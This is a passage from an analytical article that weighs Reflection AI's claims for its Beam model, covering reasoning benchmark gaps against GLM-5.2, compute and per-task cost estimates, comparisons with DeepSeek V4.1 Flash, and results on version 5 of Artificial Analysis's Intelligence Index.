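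As Pogorelec reports it, Reflection's claim is about advanced reasoning benchmarks in general, not each test, which makes it easier to defend. Averaged over Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, Beam trails GLM-5.2 by 2.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, Beam's score is 89% of GLM-5.2's and a little over halfway from GLM-5.1's to GLM-5.2's. Someone choosing between Beam and GLM-5.2 might reasonably call their performance comparable, especially if Beam is much cheaper to run.

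The average gap is small partly because GPQA Diamond leaves little room for one. On the harder and much larger test, Beam answers about 92 fewer questions correctly than GLM-5.2. "Slightly worse" describes that result more accurately than "comparable".

The deficit may also come more from gaps in Beam's knowledge than from weaker reasoning. The hummingbird question, for example, mainly tests whether a model has learned an obscure fact. Larger models tend to store more facts, and Reflection counts GLM-5.2 among the open models larger than Beam. Kimi K3, which has more than five times as many parameters as Beam, has the highest score of the four models in Reflection's comparison.

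Artificial Analysis divides HLE-Diamond, its later selection of 1,000 questions from the exam, equally between reasoning and knowledge. If the whole exam had the same balance and Beam matched GLM-5.2 on the reasoning questions, Beam would have to trail by 8.6 points on the knowledge questions to account for the overall gap. Reflection's claim about reasoning would then be right, and a company could make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving Beam a search tool. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether the gap comes from knowledge alone.

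Beam's training for brevity is another possible cause, since it might make the model stop too early on difficult questions. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam at several effort settings would help to separate the two explanations. If Beam's score were still climbing at the highest setting, longer reasoning might close part of the gap, but would reduce the efficiency that Reflection is selling. If the score levelled off well below that setting, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause.

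## The claim of three to four times less compute

Reflection claims that Beam matches GLM-5.2's reasoning with three to four times less inference compute. Beam's smaller number of active parameters accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the rest depends on Beam generating roughly half as many tokens as GLM-5.2. That is plausible, though the outside evidence is indirect. The claim is a poor guide to what Beam costs to run, especially for agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Reflection left out of its efficiency chart, is probably much harder to beat on cost than GLM-5.2.

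### The formula

Reflection estimated the compute with a simple formula, which Pogorelec reports:

compute = 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

For every token, a model does two operations with each active parameter, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a running total. Beam has 23 billion active parameters, so it performs about 46 billion operations per token. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so it performs about 80 billion. If both models wrote answers of the same length, Beam would use 1.7 times less compute.

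The token count covers everything a model generates, including the reasoning before its answer. To use three times less compute than GLM-5.2 in total, Beam has to generate 1.7 times fewer tokens, and to use four times less, it has to generate 2.3 times fewer.

GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task, 37,000 of them reasoning, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted set of tests that includes science questions and agent work. If Reflection's claim held on those tasks, Beam would write between 19,000 and 25,000 tokens per task. Other models have written similar amounts on the same version of the index, including MiniMax-M3 with 24,000 and GLM-5.1 with 26,000.

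These figures also show that it is easy to use fewer tokens than GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis placed among the less token-efficient open models at its level. GLM-5.1 is the same size, so if Beam used three to four times less compute than GLM-5.2 on these tasks, it would use only 1.8 to 2.4 times less than GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 is a much weaker model.

A fair comparison of compute also requires equal scores. Beam scores lower than GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, but GLM-5.2 also has a reasoning level, "high", below its maximum. At that level, GLM-5.2 might match Beam's score with fewer tokens than it uses at its maximum. If so, part of the claimed saving would come from comparing Beam with GLM-5.2 at a setting that uses more tokens to get a higher score.

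### How Reflection trained Beam to be brief

Reflection penalized token use during reinforcement learning to reduce the last factor in the formula. Such a penalty can make giving up on a hard task score better than attempting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. If a hard task takes 50,000 tokens and the model solves it one time in five, an attempt scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 points on average, while giving up at once scores about zero.

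Training strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward, so the model learns to give up. It then stops producing the occasional successes from which it could have learned to solve the task. Antonoglou, Reflection's technology chief, described this failure to Marshall.

Reflection penalized Beam only for tokens beyond a budget. If the budget in this example is 40,000 tokens, the penalty falls to 0.1 and an attempt earns 0.1 points on average, so trying is better than giving up. Once practice has raised the model's success rate to four in five, an attempt earns an average of 0.3 points even without a budget, and shortening it to 30,000 tokens raises the average to 0.5. The penalty then encourages shorter solutions rather than giving up, which fits Antonoglou's explanation that Beam needed a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

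His further claim, that a model loses nothing by being brief, is harder to accept. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) write that rewards for short reasoning tend to harm a model's performance and weaken its ability to reflect on its work. But reasoning models often question themselves repeatedly without becoming more accurate, so some of their text can be cut without making them less accurate. The best test would be to compare Beam with a copy trained in the same way but without the penalty.

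### Outside evidence on Beam's token use

In an early remark, Artificial Analysis described Beam's token efficiency relative to its level of intelligence, so a stronger model could use more tokens and be equally efficient. The gap between Beam's total and active parameters lowers the compute for each token but has no direct effect on how many tokens Beam generates, though 24/7 Wall St. attributed its token efficiency to that gap.

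A later measurement supports the early remark. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Beam third for time per task among the models it covers. Only GPT-6 Luna (0.5 minutes) and GPT-6.1 Terra (1.2 minutes), both OpenAI models at low effort, were faster.

Time per task is the number of output tokens divided by output speed, so Beam could have placed third by generating few tokens or by running on fast hardware. Reflection measured speeds of 126 and 199 tokens per second for each user in its own tests. At those speeds, a two-minute task would contain 15,000 to 24,000 tokens, and a five-minute task 38,000 to 60,000. Beam's third place suggests a time well under five minutes, so it generates few tokens for a reasoning model unless the server was much faster than in Reflection's tests.

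That makes Reflection's claim more believable, but it doesn't confirm the factor of three to four. The December version of the index has different tasks from the one on which GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens. A model that stops before solving a task also finishes quickly, so the ranking should be read alongside Beam's scores.

### What the formula leaves out

Reflection calls its figure an approximate comparison of compute and says it doesn't measure the cost of inference. The formula omits prompt processing, attention, and server overhead.

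Leaving the prompt out of a compute estimate makes little difference on a reasoning test. A GPQA Diamond question is short, and a model may write thousands of tokens before answering it. But an agent has to process its instructions, the files it opens and the output of every command, and it needs its whole history again at each turn. Agent tasks can take 20 to 100 turns, according to a talk by a co-founder of Artificial Analysis summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

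Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and works for 50 turns. In each turn it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of command output. The table below compares it with two agents that each write half as many tokens.

| Agent | Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read, counting repeats | Tokens processed with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 25,000 | 2.95 million | 108,500 |
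| Half as much text per turn | 50 | 12,500 | 2.64 million | 96,000 |
| Half as many turns | 25 | 12,500 | 0.85 million | 58,500 |

The last column assumes that the server caches its intermediate results for earlier text, so it processes each token only once. Even then, the formula counts only 25,000 of the original agent's 108,500 tokens.

If GLM-5.2 is the original agent and Beam is one of the briefer ones, Beam uses 3.5 times less compute by Reflection's formula in either case. Counting the tokens each model reads as well reduces this advantage to 2.0 times if Beam writes less in each turn, and to 3.2 times if it needs fewer turns. The factor of 1.7 from Beam's smaller size remains, because it applies to both reading and writing. The saving from writing fewer tokens can almost disappear if Beam still opens the same files and runs the same commands.

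Attention is the part of a model that relates each new token to earlier ones. In standard attention, doubling the number of earlier tokens doubles this work for each new token, but the formula's 46 or 80 billion operations stay the same. Both developers have reduced this work. Some of Beam's layers use only nearby text. Z.ai modified a method called DeepSeek sparse attention to cut the processing that long inputs require, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* attributes the method's low compute use to a technique called IndexShare. Without measurements at the same context length, it isn't clear which model benefits from leaving attention out of the formula.

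Long histories may also affect quality. Beam accepts a million tokens, but its attempts during reinforcement learning ran to at most 256,000, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*. An agent that exceeds that length is using Beam with a longer history than any in its reinforcement learning.

The cost of running a server depends on memory as well as arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 744 gigabytes for its weights, roughly 1.5 times the 501 or so that Beam needs. When a server handles few requests at once, it often spends more time moving parameters out of memory than calculating with them. The compressed editions of Beam reduce the amount of data to be moved, but the formula gives the same result for them as for the original.

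The drafter model that Reflection released with Beam can increase compute while lowering cost. The drafter proposes several tokens, and Beam checks them at once instead of producing them one at a time. Rejected proposals waste some arithmetic, but Beam reads its parameters from memory less often, so it usually generates text faster. Deutscher also reports that Reflection released ready-made settings for several serving engines, the programs that run a model on a server, and code that merges several calculations into one operation. A company that uses these tools well could pay noticeably less than one that doesn't for the same number of tokens from the same model.

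### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the missing rival

Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam is meant to compete with "workhorse" or "flash" models, the fast, mid-sized models that developers use for everyday work, and named DeepSeek as one of the companies that make them. By this description, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is one of the most relevant rivals for an efficiency chart. Published figures allow a rough check of his claim that Beam compares favourably with it.

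Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)* lists 16 billion active parameters for the DeepSeek model, out of 552 billion. The DeepSeek model therefore uses about 30% less compute per token than Beam and 2.5 times less than GLM-5.2. Beam uses less compute per token than GLM-5.2, but it would have to generate fewer tokens than the DeepSeek model to match that model's total compute.

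DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does write a lot, averaging 89,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort on version 4.3 of the index. By Reflection's formula, that is about 2.8 quadrillion operations per task. Beam would use less compute if it averaged fewer than 62,000 tokens on the same tasks, and its quick finish in December suggests that it might. DeepSeek's 89,000 tokens can't be fairly compared with the 19,000 to 25,000 estimated for Beam, because those estimates come from an older version of the index, whose tasks were probably shorter.

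DeepSeek also solves more tasks, so compute per solved task is a better measure than compute per attempt. Using the scores from Reflection's table, and assuming that failed attempts take as much work as successful ones, Beam would have to write fewer tokens than DeepSeek by these factors to break even:

| Measure | Beam's score | DeepSeek's score | Factor Beam needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per attempt | – | – | 1.4 |
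| Compute per solved task, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 1.6 |
| Compute per solved task, DeepSWE | 44.4 | 74.2 | 2.4 |

Antonoglou could well be right about compute per attempt and about tasks as manageable as those in Terminal-Bench. On long programming tasks, Beam's outputs would need to be shorter than DeepSeek's by about the same factor that Reflection's strongest claim requires against GLM-5.2, just to draw level with DeepSeek. Beam's efficiency doesn't help on tasks it can't solve at all.

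A token count for each model on the same tests would settle most of this. The comparison should also include GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis reports that it shares GLM-5.2's base model, so each of its tokens presumably takes the same 80 billion operations. GLM-5.3 scores much higher than GLM-5.2, so Beam would save less compute per solved task against it, unless GLM-5.3 also writes many more tokens.

### Prices and the cost of a task

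Most customers pay a provider for tokens and don't see how much compute is used. SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task, not cost per token, determines what developers can charge for a model. Artificial Analysis' June 2026 figures, from version 4.1 of its index, show how much the two can differ. The last column divides the total cost of a task, including input, by the number of output tokens.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per 1,000 output tokens |
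|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 | 1.07 cents |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 | 0.75 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | $0.05 | 0.14 cents |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $0.31 | 0.89 cents |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 | 0.96 cents |

Z.ai charges about the same per token for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, yet a task costs 84% more with GLM-5.2. Reflection hopes to exploit this kind of difference, since a model that uses fewer tokens can be cheaper to use even if each token costs more.

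Token counts alone are not a reliable guide to what a task costs. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same score as MiniMax-M3 and wrote 54% more tokens, but it cost less than a third as much per task because its tokens were priced lower.

Input also accounts for much of the cost. At GLM-5.2's output price of $4.40 per million tokens, 43,000 output tokens cost $0.19, so the other $0.27 of its $0.46 cost per task must have been for input. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's later figures show a similar split, with output accounting for $0.11 of the $0.27 cost per task. If Beam halved its output but used the same amount of input, its cost would fall by only about a fifth.

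Providers charge less for input that they already hold in a cache, and the size of that discount varies greatly. These are prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Active parameters | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 1.25 | – | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |

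GLM-5.2's output costs 3.7 times as much as DeepSeek's, and its cached input costs 43 times as much. The original 50-turn agent above costs a total of $1.00 at GLM-5.2's prices and $0.08 at DeepSeek's. In both totals, text added since the previous turn is billed at the full input price and older text at the cached price.

Beam had no price when Reflection released its weights. Marshall reported that the company was still deciding what to charge for its own hosted service, which was free during a public beta, and that partners such as Baseten would set their own prices. The other models' output prices are between 7.5 and 11 cents per million tokens for each billion active parameters. At those rates, Beam's output price would be roughly $1.70 to $2.50 per million tokens.

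At the upper end of that range, with input discounted in the same proportion, Beam's prices would be 58% of GLM-5.2's. The agent that writes half as much in each turn would then cost $0.49, and the one that needs half as many turns would cost $0.20. Both are far below GLM-5.2's $1.00, which would support Reflection's pitch against the rival it chose. But even the $0.20 agent would cost about two and a half times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash doing all 50 turns. To match DeepSeek, a provider would have to charge much less for Beam, especially for cached input.

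Buyers already had a cheaper alternative to GLM-5.2 before Reflection announced Beam. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GLM-5.2* gives an earlier DeepSeek model a score of 52 at $0.11 per task, compared with 53 at $0.44 for GLM-5.2. That fourfold difference in cost is similar to the three to four times less compute that Reflection claims for Beam.

A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't pay these prices, which DeepSeek may keep low by accepting thin margins. Such a company would need roughly the same amount of memory for either model at the same precision. Beam would then be cheaper for tasks that both models can do if it generates few enough tokens to offset DeepSeek's 30% lower compute per token, and if processing the input costs about the same for both.

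## Results from outside testers since the release

Beam scored well behind the strongest Chinese open-weight models in outside testing, as it did on Reflection's own scorecard. The only known outside capability scores for Beam are its overall scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Beam scored 30 at its release and about 17.7 on version 5 of the index, a harder set of tests introduced on 27 October 2026. GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 32 on version 5. Beam's scores don't show whether it matches GLM-5.2.

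The individual scores on the scorecard still come from Reflection's own testing. The revisions in its November technical report are too small to affect the large gaps. Outside testers may never check some of the scores. Artificial Analysis still used five of the scorecard's tests in its index in July (Terminal-Bench 2.1, tau3 banking, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt), but it now lists them as legacy tests.

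### The nine tests in version 5

Version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table shows the weights and task counts from Artificial Analysis and the best scores it reported on 27 October. "Private" means the developer of a model can't see the tasks or can't see the answers. The open-weight column includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its model weights weren't out yet. A dash means the announcement included no figure.

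| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Private | Best score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes office projects and delivers files | 91 | 15% | Yes | 1812 (Elo) | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates work in business software | 657 | 5% | Yes | 78 | – |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No | 33 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes | 46 | 28 |
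| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works on a command line | 66 | 10% | No | 67 | 67 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research on a command line | 70 | 15% | No | 63 | 34 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves physics research problems | 40 | 10% | Yes | 72 | 45 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions or abstains | 3,000 | 15% | Yes | 48 | – |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% | No | 68 | 37 |

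The private tests make up 60% of the index. Developers can't train their models on the answers to these tests, but they can still train them on similar tasks.

Two of the tests need converting before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so the leader's 1812 becomes about 66 out of 100. AA-Omniscience enters the index as two parts, with accuracy weighted at 10% and avoiding made-up answers at 5%. The 48 in the table is the test's own combined score.

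A model's overall score can combine very different results. In Raschka's figures, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has an index score of 26, the average of its scores of 40.6 on office work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general knowledge. A company that wants a coding model would learn more from the coding score than from the index score.

### Beam's scores on the index

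FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, reported both of Beam's scores second-hand. At its release, Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models, 16 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The score of about 17.7 comes from a later FutureSearch forecast.

Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, so the fall from 30 to 17.7 doesn't mean that Beam got worse. Nor can GLM-5.2's 53 from August be compared with Beam's 30.

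Artificial Analysis discussed the leading models when it announced version 5, but not Beam, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. According to the announcement, no model with released weights scored above 32, so GLM-5.2 could be at most about 14 points ahead of Beam, and may be level or behind. The same limit applies to Kimi K3 if Moonshot published its weights in July as planned.

Beam's score of 17.7 might understate what it can do. Artificial Analysis lists an effort setting beside many models' names but gives none for Beam 1.0. If it used a setting lower than Reflection's 512, Beam probably lost points. Effort strongly affects scores on version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, and the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings is 20 points, up from 10 on the previous version.

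Even so, effort would have to make a large difference to the score for Beam to match the leading Chinese models. Its score is 55% of GLM-5.3's, compared with 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 77% on AutomationBench and 73% on DeepSWE in Reflection's scorecard. Harder tests tend to widen such gaps, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the scorecard overstated Beam's relative performance.

Beam's standing among American open-weight models has also fallen. On the scorecard, it beat Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling on every coding and tool-use test where both had scores. But the newer Inkling 2 Small, also open-weight, scores about 30.6 on version 5, according to FutureSearch.

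### Why open models fell further behind

The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one on version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind on version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The best model whose weights anyone could download that day was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the increase comes from leaving out problems that the leading models all solve, which makes the same difference in ability look larger. The hard subset of CritPt v2 omits 30 of the full set's 70 problems because seven leading models solved each of them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models can solve all 30 of the easier problems, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

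The older index had the opposite problem. In August, Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, a model more than 25 times its size. The small model may be that good, or the index may be missing differences that harder tests would reveal.

A more worrying possibility is contamination, or at least heavy training on tasks resembling the public tests. Coding scores offer some support for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both score about 74 on DeepSWE, whose tasks and solutions anyone can download. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis measured 28 for the updated DeepSeek model and 42 for GPT-6 Astra. That 14-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

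However, FrontierCode also grades differently. DeepSWE gives credit if the hidden tests pass, while FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. It uses tests and a list of criteria applied by another language model, and a solution that fails any essential check scores zero. Maintainers may reject working code, for instance because it ignores the project's conventions. DeepSeek's model might therefore be as good as GPT-6 Astra at writing code that works but worse at writing code that maintainers would accept. Grading both models' DeepSWE solutions by FrontierCode's criteria would help to separate the effect of private tasks from the effect of stricter grading.

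The rest of the index gives more support to the idea that the new tests reward different skills. The table below multiplies the difference between Claude Opus 5.5's and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores on each test by that test's weight. DeepSeek's 28 was the best open-weight result on FrontierCode, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have scored higher.

| Test | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the 12-point gap |
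|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and the two that aren't private account for more than half of the gap. The other five tests, three of them private, add about one point in total. The largest difference in the table is on HLE-Diamond, which draws on questions that have been public since 2025. These results suggest that contamination isn't the main reason open models had looked so close to closed ones, because contamination should make the gap narrow on public tests and wide on private ones.

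Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on Terminal-Bench-Science it trails GPT-6 Astra by 29 points, or about 3.6 standard errors. Both tests are public, take place on a command line, and give credit only if every check passes. The obvious difference is that Terminal-Bench-Science requires scientific research as well as skill with a terminal. Familiarity could also contribute to the gap, because Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index and developers have had longer to practise on ordinary command-line work.

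Older public scores are therefore a poor guide to how open models will do on unfamiliar or specialised work, whether or not anyone trained on the answers. They seem more reliable for comparing Beam with its Chinese rivals. If contamination had inflated the Chinese scores much more than Beam's, Beam should have gained on GLM-5.3 when most of the index became private, but it fell further behind. This is only indirect evidence, because 40% of the index is still public and comparing only the private part would require Beam's scores on the individual tests.

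### Chinese models since 5 October

Two of the Chinese developers on the scorecard have newer models. DeepSeek has updated V4.1 Flash, apparently on 17 October, and Moonshot has followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The version of Qwen3.8-Max that Artificial Analysis lists is labelled "0902", which suggests 2 September, so it probably predates the scorecard. GLM-5.3 has no new version label.

In early November, Artificial Analysis also published scores for particular fields of work, each combining several of its tests:

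| Model | Finance | Strategy and operations | Law | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 61 | 58 | 58 | 65 | 62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 53 | 58 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (0902) | 45 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42 | 47 | 36 | 39 | 38 | 39 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in strategy and operations but 15 behind in engineering. Three of the four tests used for the strategy score are private, which is further evidence that the type of work matters more than whether the tasks are public.

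In the table, Qwen3.8-Max beats the updated DeepSeek model in four fields, ties with it in healthcare and trails it in one, so it would probably score at least as high on the whole index. But Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 as the leaders among models with released weights. The most likely reason is that Alibaba hadn't released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would mean companies couldn't download it, even though Reflection described it as an open model.

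The DeepSeek update matters most for a company choosing between Beam and a Chinese model of similar size, because the updated model scores about 14 points higher than Beam on version 5 of the index. It's unclear how much DeepSeek improved the model, since the October scorecard and version 5 use different tests.

Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and FutureSearch gives its score as 46.5. That widens Beam's deficit to the best downloadable Chinese model from about 14 points to 29, although running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes far more hardware. Google's closed model Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index one day after version 5 appeared, and another closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was leading by early December. The 12-point gap between open and closed models therefore applies only to 27 October.
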